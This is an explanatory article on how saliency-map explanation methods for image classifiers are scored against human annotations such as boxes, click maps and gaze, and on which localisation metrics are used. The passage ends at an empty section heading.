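# Evaluating image explanation methods against human annotations

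## Saliency maps, human annotations and the three claims a test can support

A saliency map assigns each pixel or patch of an image a number for its importance to a model's output. The procedures that compute these maps are called explanation methods. Researchers use them to find out what an image-recognition model responds to, and they need a way to tell good maps from bad ones. One popular way is to have people mark the part of the image that matters and then measure how well the map agrees. Another is a guessing game in which a player sees only the parts of an image selected using the map. Both tests produce a number, and a major difficulty is working out what that number is evidence for.

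### What a classifier computes

Most of the models in question are image classifiers. For an image $x$, a classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*). A final step, the softmax, commonly turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw scores for their visualisations, because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall.

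A hypothetical classifier was trained on holiday photographs in which nearly every boat floats on water. Its score for "boat" rises when a picture contains a hull and a mast, but also when it contains a stretch of water. The water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't part of what people mean by the label. The classifier still labels most photographs correctly, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

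### How the common methods make a map

The simplest saliency maps are gradients. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, which needs a single backward pass through the network, and kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. A high value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

Gradient maps tend to be speckled. To reduce the speckle, SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond about 50 copies.

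Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Striving for Simplicity*, also sends a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, but drops it at every unit where the signal is negative or the unit was inactive. This produces crisp pictures that are not true gradients.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. It weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, giving $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. On VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the result is a 14 by 14 grid that looks like a soft blob when enlarged to cover the photograph.

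LIME and RISE don't need access to the model's internals. LIME divides the image into superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels) and records the model's output on many versions of the image with some patches altered. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs and uses each patch's coefficient as its importance.

RISE, the work of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers the image $I$ with many random masks $M$ and gives each pixel $\lambda$ the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

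$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,]$$

Here $f$ is the model's score for the class and $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. If the boat score stays high whenever the water is in view, the water gets a high value.

These procedures can produce different maps for the same model and photograph, and looking at the maps does not settle which to believe. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle might be an artefact of the gradient, or might mark scattered pixels that really are central to the network's decision. They had no true map to compare with, so they inspected examples for "visual coherence", which meant highlights on the object and not on the background. That criterion would count against every map of the boat classifier that shows the water.

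### Agreement, recognition and dependence

A test of a saliency map can support at least three different claims, and much confusion comes from treating a test of one claim as evidence for another.

Localisation accuracy is how closely the map agrees in position with the human reference, which is a region or map that people have supplied. For the boat photograph, the reference might be an outline of the boat, and a simple score called the pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest-valued point falls inside it. Recognisability is how easily people can identify the class from the highlighted parts alone. Faithfulness is how well the highlighted regions match those the model's output depends on, which researchers often test by deleting regions and recording how the output changes.

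The boat example shows how these three claims differ. A map confined to the hull and mast localises the boat well and would let most people recognise it, but it leaves out half of what drives the classifier. A map that covers both boat and water is more faithful but scores lower on localisation. A map concentrated on a blank stretch of white hull lies wholly inside the boat's outline but gives a viewer almost nothing to recognise.

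Selvaraju and colleagues tested the three claims more or less separately. To test localisation, they drew boxes from the maps and compared them with annotators' boxes. To test something close to recognisability, they showed visualisations to 43 online workers and asked which of two object categories each one depicted. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, against 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. They also did better with deconvolution, an older method, than with guided backpropagation, scoring 53.33%, even though Selvaraju and colleagues thought the deconvolution pictures were less attractive.

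To test faithfulness, they covered patches of each image in turn, recorded how much the network's score changed, and correlated those changes with the saliency map over 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This supports ranking Guided Grad-CAM higher, but it is weak evidence that either map describes the network closely, since a correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the pattern unexplained and covering patches is only one way to measure how the score depends on the image.

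### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and the rest of this discussion depends on that distinction. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They took both terms from earlier work and were writing about language models, but their argument isn't specific to text. They objected that many authors evaluated one quality and let readers assume the other. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they added that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model is correct.

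From this they derived a strict rule that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided labels. People cannot judge whether a map matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood that reasoning they would not need the map. An explanation must also work when the model is wrong, and then the human label doesn't show what the model did. The reasoning behind the rule seems right, although it excludes the evidence that is easiest to collect, and the tests that remain (deletion and similar methods) have their own problems.

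A saliency map can be useful even if it misrepresents the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its answer. An image version could highlight the boat when the answer is correct and a corner of the sky when it is not. A test in which people perform better with the maps therefore establishes that the maps help, but not that they describe the model accurately.

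Localisation accuracy is only a proxy for plausibility. People expect a saliency map for the label "boat" to highlight the boat. But overlap scores don't measure how people react to a map, so they can't show whether it convinces anyone.

### Two senses of "ground truth"

Papers on this subject often call the human reference the ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of the phrase. It can mean the features that determine the label in the world. For "boat" these include the hull and the mast but not the water, since a boat on a trailer is still a boat. It can also mean the features that drive the model's output, right or wrong, which for the boat classifier include the water.

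The model's sense can be written as a subtraction. If $S_j$ is some component of the image and $x \setminus S_j$ is the image with that component removed, its importance is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Suppose the boat score is 0.90 on the full photograph, 0.55 with the water replaced by sand and 0.40 with the boat painted out. Measured by the drop in score, the water has an importance of 0.35 and the boat 0.50. If an outline of the boat were treated as ground truth, the water's importance would be zero.

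Even this is a simplification because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, maps of this type assume that parts of the input contribute independently. If the classifier used water as evidence only when a mast was also in view, no single number for the water would describe its role.

Human annotations can at best provide information about the world, because an annotator knows what a boat is but not how the classifier works. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by the road. A map that correctly highlights the road would score poorly against the car's bounding box. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe the problem more generally in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. The reference for each image is the same whichever model is being studied, so a given map gets the same score for a classifier that uses the water around a boat and for one that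 ignores it. Their experiments used tabular data, but they describe this problem as common in work on images.

The practice is still widespread. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 works that introduced a metric for explanations, or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 works, compares explanations with a ground truth that comes with the dataset. Of these works, 69 used human-annotated data and 50 used synthetic data, in which researchers build the examples and so control what determines the label. The count covers text and tables as well as images. It leaves out papers that only apply an existing metric, so it probably understates how often researchers run such comparisons. The reviewers classify comparisons with human-annotated data as tests of plausibility and those with synthetic data as tests of fidelity,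 their word for faithfulness.

### One score, two unknowns

A localisation score depends on the model, which may or may not use the region people marked, and on the explanation method, which may or may not show what the model uses. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the resulting ambiguity with a pair of heatmaps. For the boat, simplified to a model that relies on one thing or the other, it looks like this:

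| | The map shows what the model uses | The map does not show what the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the boat** | Map on the boat, high score | Map on the water, low score |
| **The model relies on the water** | Map on the water, low score | Map on the boat, high score |

A high score is equally consistent with a sound model whose map is accurate and a model that relies on a shortcut that its map does not show. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) argue in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that such evaluations confound the correctness of the explanation with that of the model. Their example is a baseball bat classifier that may respond to the hitter and the glove instead. High test accuracy does not rule this out, because hitters and gloves also appear with bats in the test photographs.

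A saliency map that scores poorly against human annotations can still be valuable. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Few annotators asked to mark what makes someone a doctor would have outlined the hair, so the maps would presumably have had a poor localisation score, but they revealed a real defect. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

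When the model and the images are fixed, differences in score come from the explanation methods. On the same VGG-16 network, Selvaraju and colleagues report a localisation error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for boxes drawn from plain gradients. They also list 57.20% for CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor, but CAM requires a modified network, which made more classification errors, so that comparison changes both the model and the method. Even when the model is fixed, the comparison ranks methods by how well they agree with people. If the model relies on water, the top-ranked method may be the one whose maps show this least.

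When the explanation method is fixed, differences come from the models. In another of their experiments, 54 workers compared Guided Grad-CAM maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers' average rating was 1.27 in favour of VGG-16 as the more reliable network. This experiment used human ratings instead of a localisation score, but the reasoning is the same and has the same weakness, because it assumes that the method works about equally well on both networks.

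### The order of the task

When designing a test, it is best to choose the claim first, because the reference, score and controls depend on it. If the claim is that a method reveals what the boat classifier uses, an outline of the boat is the wrong reference, whatever the score. If the claim is that the maps find boats, the outline is a reasonable reference. The next choice is the score, which could be based on whether the map's highest point falls inside the outline or on how much of its importance does. The controls come last. A comparison of methods should keep the model fixed, and a comparison of models should keep the method fixed. A map that doesn't depend on the model, such as a blob in the middle of the frame, should be scored the same way, because photographers tend to put the boat there.

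## What people are asked to mark: boxes, outlines, clicks and gaze

A localisation score compares a saliency map with a human reference. Researchers have collected these references by asking people to draw a box around an object, trace its edge, click on the parts that identify it, or look at the picture while an eye tracker records their gaze. These tasks record different information, so the same map can score well against one reference and badly against another.

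### Four references for one dog

Suppose a photograph shows a dog standing on a lawn, side-on, with its head turned towards the camera. A red ball lies nearby.

In a photo of a dog, a bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains the dog. An outline, also called a segmentation mask, follows the dog's edge. Both mark where the dog is, but the outline is more exact because a box also includes the grass between the legs. Neither shows which parts of the dog matter more, so a pixel on the rump counts as much as a pixel on the eye.

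Clicks instead mark the parts a person thinks identify the dog, so they would mostly land on the face. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) describes this pattern in ClickMe, a large collection of click maps. The maps stay largely on the object, as an outline does, but favour its front or face.

Gaze records where a person looked, which depends on their task. Someone with no task would probably look at the dog's face and then the ball.

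Suppose four explanation methods produce maps that peak in four different places. The pointing game would probably score them like this:

| Highest point of the map | Box | Outline | Clicks | Gaze, no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's muzzle | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| The dog's flank | hit | hit | miss | miss |
| The grass between its legs | hit | miss | miss | miss |
| The red ball | miss | miss | miss | hit |

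The method that highlights the flank ties for first place when scored against the outline but fails when scored against the clicks, even though the model and the map are the same in both cases.

The size of a human reference can depend much more on the task for scenes than for single objects. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) compared spontaneous gaze, deliberate pointing with the eyes, and drawing on the same images, and combined every area that any participant selected. For photographs of single objects, the three tasks covered similar shares of the image (11.0%, 9.1% and 14.3%). For indoor scenes, drawing covered 73.7%, while the two gaze tasks covered 18.5% and 20.9%. Almost any explanation map would score a hit against a reference that covers three quarters of the image.

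### Clicktionary and ClickMe

People asked to click on the important parts of an image can click carelessly or everywhere. A game gives them a reason to be selective. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduces one called Clicktionary, inspired by an earlier guessing game, Peekaboom. It pairs two people online, a teacher who sees the whole image and a student who starts with a blank one. As the teacher drags the mouse, small squares of the image appear on the student's screen, and the student types guesses until one is right. Teams that need fewer squares get better scores.

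Some of the rules are meant to stop teachers from distorting the maps. Once the teacher has started, a new square appears every 50 to 300 milliseconds until the student names the object. Each square must lie close to the one before, so teachers can't scatter squares across the picture. Linsley and colleagues worried that teachers with more freedom might convey the category through the shape the squares made rather than through what the squares showed.

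Clicktionary needs two players at once, which limited it to a few hundred images. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) describes ClickMe, which replaces the student with a neural network. The player sees an image with its category written above it and paints over the parts most useful for recognising it. The network receives only those parts, in patches somewhat larger than the player's marks. A round ends when the correct category is among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds, and the player earns points for the time left. In eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

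The evidence suggests that playing with a network did not teach players to mark what helps networks instead of what helps people. The 200 most active players succeeded in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second, so they apparently did not learn which marks worked best with the network. On ten images that appeared in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps had a correlation of 0.59, about the same as between two separate runs of Clicktionary, though ten images is a small sample.

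The researchers kept the maps from every round, including the roughly half in which the network failed. A ClickMe map therefore records what a player thought was informative, whether or not it was enough for the network to succeed.

Researchers still use the collection. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares saliency maps with it to judge how closely a model's evidence resembles people's. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the most accurate recent models match the collection less well than some older ones.

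### Turning clicks into a probability map

One player's marks form a map of zeros and ones. Let $b_i(x)$ be 1 if player $i$ marked pixel $x$ and 0 otherwise. With $n$ players, the combined map is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i(x)$$

which is the proportion of players who marked that pixel. If nine of ten players mark the dog's muzzle, six the ears and one the ball, those regions get values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Researchers usually blur the result, because a mark that lands a few pixels to the left means the same thing.

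*RClicks* (2024), a study of clicks in interactive image editing, builds its maps slightly differently. It adds one at every clicked pixel, smooths the map with a Gaussian blur and divides by the total, so that the values add up to one. It also has a weighting step specific to its task. This gives a distribution of clicks over the image, much like the maps that vision scientists make from eye fixations. The width of the blur is a matter of judgement because nobody knows the true density of clicks, so the RClicks researchers built several sets of maps with different widths.

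Both procedures need many players per image to give fine gradations. ClickMe averages about 2.4 maps per image, so before blurring, most of its combined maps can take only a few values. It is better suited to computing averages over thousands of images than to judging a single image.

### Evidence that clicked regions help recognition

Players might be wrong about which regions are informative. To check, Linsley and colleagues ran a recognition test with 120 online workers, who had 550 milliseconds to view each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. The researchers scrambled each picture except for a region that they uncovered in order of importance. The order came from a ClickMe map for half of the workers and from a Salicon map for the other half. Salicon is a dataset of mouse movements recorded while people viewed images freely, so its maps show which regions catch the eye.

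The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy when 40% of the important features were visible, or 6% of the image's pixels. The Salicon group reached its best accuracy only when the whole image was visible. The researchers had equalised the total area of the two kinds of map, so ClickMe's advantage did not come from showing more of the image.

This is good evidence that clicks identify more recognisable regions than free viewing does, at least for this task. However, the task probably gave clicks an advantage. The images came from only eight categories, four of them animals. A glimpse of a face is enough to answer "animal", and ClickMe maps of animals nearly always emphasise the face. The test also compared clicks only with eye-catching regions, so it doesn't show whether a click map would do better than a piece of the same size cut from the object's outline.

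Clicktionary players were not simply marking what stood out. Their maps had a correlation of only 0.14 with Salicon maps of the same images, and close to zero with the output of two programs that predict where people look.

### Ten annotators with a lasso

Asking several people directly is a simpler way to get a graded reference than building a game. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) had ten online workers per image draw a lasso around the areas that explain the target object. They combined the ten drawings into a mask that is brighter where more workers marked the image. The benchmark covers 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and 100 from ImageNet.

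The researchers then deleted everything outside the object's exact outline to correct for shaky hands. This also removed any context that annotators had marked deliberately. Even if all ten had circled the water under a boat, the finished mask would not include it.

To see whether the extra detail was useful, they scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 cat and dog photographs against both the graded mask and the plain outline, and asked 200 other workers to rate the maps. The workers' ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores from the graded mask and 0.268 with scores from the outline. The graded mask is thus the better proxy for plausibility, although its scores account for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings. Part of the remaining variation seems to arise because raters were harsher on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that spilled onto the background.

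Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark tests whether an explanation agrees with people. They assume that the explanation is already faithful to the model and say that the benchmark does not measure this.

### Gaze depends on the task

Eye tracking appeals to researchers because people don't have to decide what to mark, but a gaze map is hard to interpret without knowing what the viewers were trying to do. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, measured how the task affected gaze, using 20 people and 160 images. Participants first looked freely at each image for five seconds. In a later session, they saw the same images with a category label and typed why the label fitted. While explaining, they concentrated on fewer and smaller areas and looked less often at things unrelated to the labelled object. Since the free viewing came first, familiarity with the images may account for some of the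 difference.

The researchers then extended the explanation task to 62 people and used their eye movements to sort them into a "focused" group, who looked mainly at a few key features, and an "explorative" group, who looked at more of the image. Two data scientists graded the typed explanations, and people with a more explorative gaze tended to get better grades (a correlation of 0.48 after controlling for English skill). The published reference includes only the explorative group's gaze. This makes sense for comparing saliency maps with good explainers, but the reference no longer represents how people in general look at these images. The grades may also have partly rewarded thoroughness, because someone who lists more features probably looks at more of them.

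Eye tracking is slow, so Yang and colleagues trained a network, the Human Saliency Imitator, to predict the gaze map from an image and its label. On images held out from training, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the real maps. They then used it to produce reference maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ranked three explanation methods by their average difference per pixel from these maps. RISE came closest at 0.44, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.70 and guided backpropagation at 0.89. Because the reference maps were predicted rather than recorded from people, the network's errors affect the ranking. Its maps are also smooth and tend towards the centre, while guided backpropagation traces edges, so some of that method's difference may reflect texture rather than position.

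### Marking an image to answer a question

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about an image. These questions can concern any part of the image, unlike category labels, which usually refer to one object, so the reference annotations need to change with the question. Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected such annotations in the VQA-HAT dataset for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). For a photograph of a tennis match, participants attended to the floor when asked about the type of surface, and to the player and racket when asked about the game.

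Participants started with a blurred image and sharpened parts of it by rubbing with the mouse. The researchers tried three versions of the task and tested each by showing the partly sharpened images to new people, who had to answer the question:

| What the annotator saw | New people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, original image, question and answer | 71.2% |
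| *Comparison: new people saw the full original image* | 80.0% |

Annotators who didn't know the answer often stopped too early. Someone asked how many players were in view, for example, might sharpen two and miss the third. Annotators who could see the original image had to imagine what another person would need, and they did worst. Das and colleagues chose the version in which annotators knew the answer but saw only the blurred image, and had 800 workers produce maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs.

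These maps include some searching as well as evidence, since people sometimes unblur regions that turn out to be irrelevant, as *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) notes. Different maps can also be sufficient for the same answer. Das and colleagues point out that if a region showing a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present?", any larger region containing the cat is too. They add that defining the smallest necessary region in pixels is an ill-posed problem, since people can often still answer after random pixels are removed.

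### HumanVQA: gaze beside model maps

The most recent work varies the viewing task. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the eyes of 49 students on 200 photographs. Of these students, 27 described what a person in the picture was paying attention to, and 22 described the whole scene.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed people each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, with the question either before or after it, in all four combinations. The study has 153 participants, 960 pairs of image and question from ten benchmarks, and 35,136 trials. Accuracy rose from 66.9% when people glimpsed the image before reading the question to 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. One participant's agreement with the majority of the others also rose, from 0.37 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and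 1 is perfect. These figures are for answers, not maps, but they suggest that a clear task makes the human reference more consistent.

Twenty of the participants took part in person while a webcam recorded their gaze. For 90 of the items, the researchers compared the gaze maps with saliency maps from four vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They made the saliency maps with D-RISE, a relative of RISE. Maps from CLIP-B/16 and SigLIP, which encode the image separately from the question, were diffuse, like the gaze of people who had not yet read the question. Maps from Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-11B, which process the image and question together, were more concentrated, like the gaze of people who had read it.

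The parallel is weak. Kang and colleagues measured spread, the share of the image where a map's values fall in the upper half of their range, not overlap. A saliency map centred on the dog and a gaze map centred on the ball could have the same spread even if their highlighted areas did not overlap. When the researchers extended the measurement to eleven models, two Qwen models had the most concentrated maps (0.27 to 0.30 of the image), and the other nine lay between 0.34 and 0.45 with no ordering by type. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and webcam gaze data is coarse.

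### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

People don't fully agree with each other, which limits how well any saliency map can agree with them. When two ClickMe players marked the same image, their maps had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two unrelated images. In VQA-HAT, different people's maps for the same question had an average correlation of 0.623. A saliency map that scores 0.5 on either collection is therefore closer to human performance than it would be if people agreed perfectly.

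When each image has several annotators, researchers can estimate the ceiling on agreement by comparing split halves. They divide the annotators at random into two groups, average the maps within each group, correlate the two averages, and repeat with new divisions. Across 1,000 divisions, Linsley and colleagues found mean correlations of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 in three runs of Clicktionary.

A split-half correlation $r$ describes a panel of half the real size, so it understates the reliability of the full panel. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

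$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this correction to people's ratings of images and takes $\sqrt{R}$ as the ceiling. The square root is needed because even a perfect prediction of people's average rating would be compared with a noisy measurement of that average. The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent and that the two halves are equally reliable.

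In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), for example, a split-half correlation of 0.356 between people's ratings gives a reliability of 0.525, and the square root of that puts the ceiling at about 0.72. The study's estimated ceiling rises from 0.366 with one rating per image to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The study used ratings rather than maps, but the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of roughly 0.94 for Clicktionary's 0.79. Disagreement among annotators can't explain a saliency map's score if it is far below that ceiling.

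The square root also explains how a model can match people's maps better than people match each other. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) trained a network to predict VQA-HAT maps, and its predictions did this by a margin of 0.045. Each person's map contains that person's quirks, and a good prediction of the consensus contains fewer of them. In principle, a perfect consensus map could reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.623}$, or about 0.79, with a single person's map. The correlation between two people's maps is therefore a practical benchmark but not an upper limit, and a score that divides by it, as ClickMe's does, can exceed 100%.

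Interpreting a model's score requires a simple baseline as well as the level of agreement between people. In VQA-HAT, a plain blob in the centre of the frame, which depends on neither the image nor the question, has a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. That is almost three quarters of the agreement between people. Attention maps from the models of the time scored only 0.25 to 0.26. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) likewise found only weak positive correlations for guided backpropagation and for a method that covers parts of the image.

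Many collections of boxes and outlines have only one annotation per object, so they can't be used to estimate how well people agree with each other, which is the ceiling for an explanation method's score. Having a second person annotate a sample of the images makes this estimate possible with little extra work.

### When annotators disagree

Some disagreement between annotators is noise from a slipped mouse or a lazy worker, and adding more annotators will average it out. Some comes from unclear instructions, as with the VQA-HAT annotators who did not know when to stop, and the remedy is to rewrite the task. The rest can reflect real differences in how people recognize an object. If half of the annotators identify a dog by its face and half by its whole silhouette, the average map will match neither group's maps.

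Clicktionary shows signs of such a split. Linsley and colleagues separated the pairs who needed few squares from those who needed many, and the two groups' maps were visibly different. The efficient pairs concentrated on fewer spots. Agreement was also higher within each group than in the whole pool (0.94 and 0.89 against 0.88 in the first run, 0.92 and 0.84 against 0.79 in the second). Smaller groups should give noisier averages and therefore lower agreement, so this suggests that the groups had different strategies.

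When groups of annotators disagree, it is better to score the saliency map against each group or each annotator separately and report the spread. Researchers who need a single reference can keep one group, as Yang and colleagues did, provided that they fix the criterion for choosing it before seeing how the explanation methods score. Otherwise they could choose the annotators who favor a particular method. If people's annotations of the same image agree no more than annotations of unrelated images, that image can't be used to rank methods, and researchers should report how many such images they dropped.

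### Matching the reference to the claim

Researchers can choose an annotation task by writing down the claim they want to test and asking annotators to do what it describes. If the claim is that the maps find dogs, outlines of the dogs are enough. If the claim is that the maps pick out the features people use to recognise dogs, the reference should come from several players of a guessing game, and the researchers should check it on new viewers. If the claim is that the maps resemble human attention, the people whose gaze is recorded need to be given the same question as the model before they see the image. Annotators must also be able to do the task. Anyone can click on a dog's face, but outlining a lung lesion takes a radiologist. Human annotations can't provide the reference for a claim about what the model uses, whatever the task.

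## Computing localisation accuracy

Once researchers have a saliency map and a human reference, they need a formula that turns the pair into a number. The common formulas can give opposite verdicts on the same map, and the reason is easiest to see on a map small enough to work through by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & \mathbf{18} & \mathbf{16} & 2 \\ 2 & \mathbf{14} & \mathbf{12} & 2 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

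The bold cells are the human reference, a box around the object. The sixteen values add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the map's total. Most of the importance lies on the object, but the highest value, 20, is in the bottom right corner. In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $G$ is the set of pixels in the human reference, and $|G|$ is the number of pixels in $G$.

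### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to test whether a map can pick out one named object in a crowded scene. They chose a category that was present in the image, computed the map for it, and counted a hit if the highest point fell on any annotated instance of that category. For each category $c$,

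$$\mathrm{Acc}_c = \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}$$

and the final score is the mean over categories. The worked map is a miss, because its peak is in the corner.

Averaging over categories gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. If a method hits 81 of 90 people and 2 of 10 neckties, it has hit 83% of the objects, but its score is the mean of 90% and 20%, or 55%.

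Zhang and colleagues also widened every reference by 15 pixels on each side. Some of the maps they compared were only 7 pixels on the shorter side, so the position of the peak was imprecise after they enlarged the map to fit an image whose shorter side was 224 pixels. The margin matters most for small objects. A 30 by 30 pixel box grows to 60 by 60, four times its original area. Published pointing-game scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same margin.

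The score depends only on the map's peak. Zhang and colleagues intended this, so that a method wouldn't have to highlight the whole object and the maps would need hardly any processing. The score also doesn't depend on whether the classifier labels the image correctly. Because a large object is hard to miss, they reported a separate result for images in which the object covered less than a quarter of the frame and another category was present. On PASCAL VOC, their best method scored 85.1% on all images and 72.3% on these harder ones.

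*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), like earlier work, treats the original pointing game as too easy. It therefore counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss, and sets the threshold so that the points above it hold a chosen share of the map's total. On the map from the worked example, the peak alone scores 0, the three highest cells score 0.67, and all fourteen positive cells score 0.29.

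### Energy share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed an energy-based pointing game that uses the whole map instead of its peak. The score is the fraction of the map's total positive importance that lies inside the reference:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i}$$

The worked map scores (18 + 16 + 14 + 12)/100 = 0.60. A uniform map would score 0.25 because the box covers a quarter of the image, so the method placed 2.4 times as much importance on the object as a uniform map would. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses the same formula and calls it relevance mass accuracy.

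Energy share depends on how a method scales its values. Adding 10 to every cell of the worked map lowers the score to 0.38, and squaring every value raises it to 0.67, though neither changes the order of the cells. Some of the difference between two methods' scores can therefore come from a processing step that has little to do with which parts of the image they highlight. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one positive value per pixel, and reported whichever worked best for each method and score.

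Energy share and the pointing game can give very different results for the same maps. *G-CAME* (2023) compared two methods for explaining object detectors, D-RISE and G-CAME. The highest point of the D-RISE maps fell inside the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of their energy did. The corresponding figures for G-CAME were 98% and more than 65%.

### Top-K overlap

Arras and colleagues also proposed a score that uses only the order of the pixels, which they call relevance rank accuracy. Let $K$ be the number of pixels in the reference, and let $P_K$ be the $K$ pixels with the highest values. Then

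$$R = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{|G|}$$

In the worked map, $K$ is 4. The four highest values are 20, 18, 16 and 14, and three of them are inside the box, so the score is 0.75. Adding a constant to every value, squaring the values, or raising the corner cell from 20 to 2,000 would not change the score.

Energy share requires only that most of the relevance lies on the object, not that the map covers all of it. Arras and colleagues say this of both their scores, but it is less true of top-K overlap, which reaches 1 only if the $K$ highest pixels are exactly the reference pixels. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only by its muzzle. The muzzle fills only a few of the $K$ places, and pixels that hardly matter fill the rest, so much of the score depends on how the method happened to order those pixels (or on how the software breaks ties).

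### Intersection over union

The next score requires a yes-or-no map. Researchers choose a threshold $\tau$, keep the set $S$ of pixels with values of at least $\tau$, and divide the area that $S$ shares with the reference by the area that the two cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

This is the Jaccard index, a general measure of how similar two sets are. At a threshold of 10, five cells of the worked map remain, four of them in the box, and the score is 4/5, or 0.80. At a threshold of 15, three cells remain, two of them in the box. The union still has five cells, so the score falls to 2/5, or 0.40.

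There is no standard threshold. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) lists the rules used in earlier papers, several of which cut the map at 15% or 20% of its maximum. Either rule gives the worked map an IoU of 0.67. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) cuts gradient maps at one standard deviation above the mean. For the worked map, that threshold is about 13 and gives an IoU of 0.60. Researchers can defend each of these choices, so an IoU published without its threshold is hard to interpret.

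After thresholding, IoU weights all kept pixels equally. It also penalises a map for covering only part of the object, even if the model uses only that part.

### Why the verdicts differ

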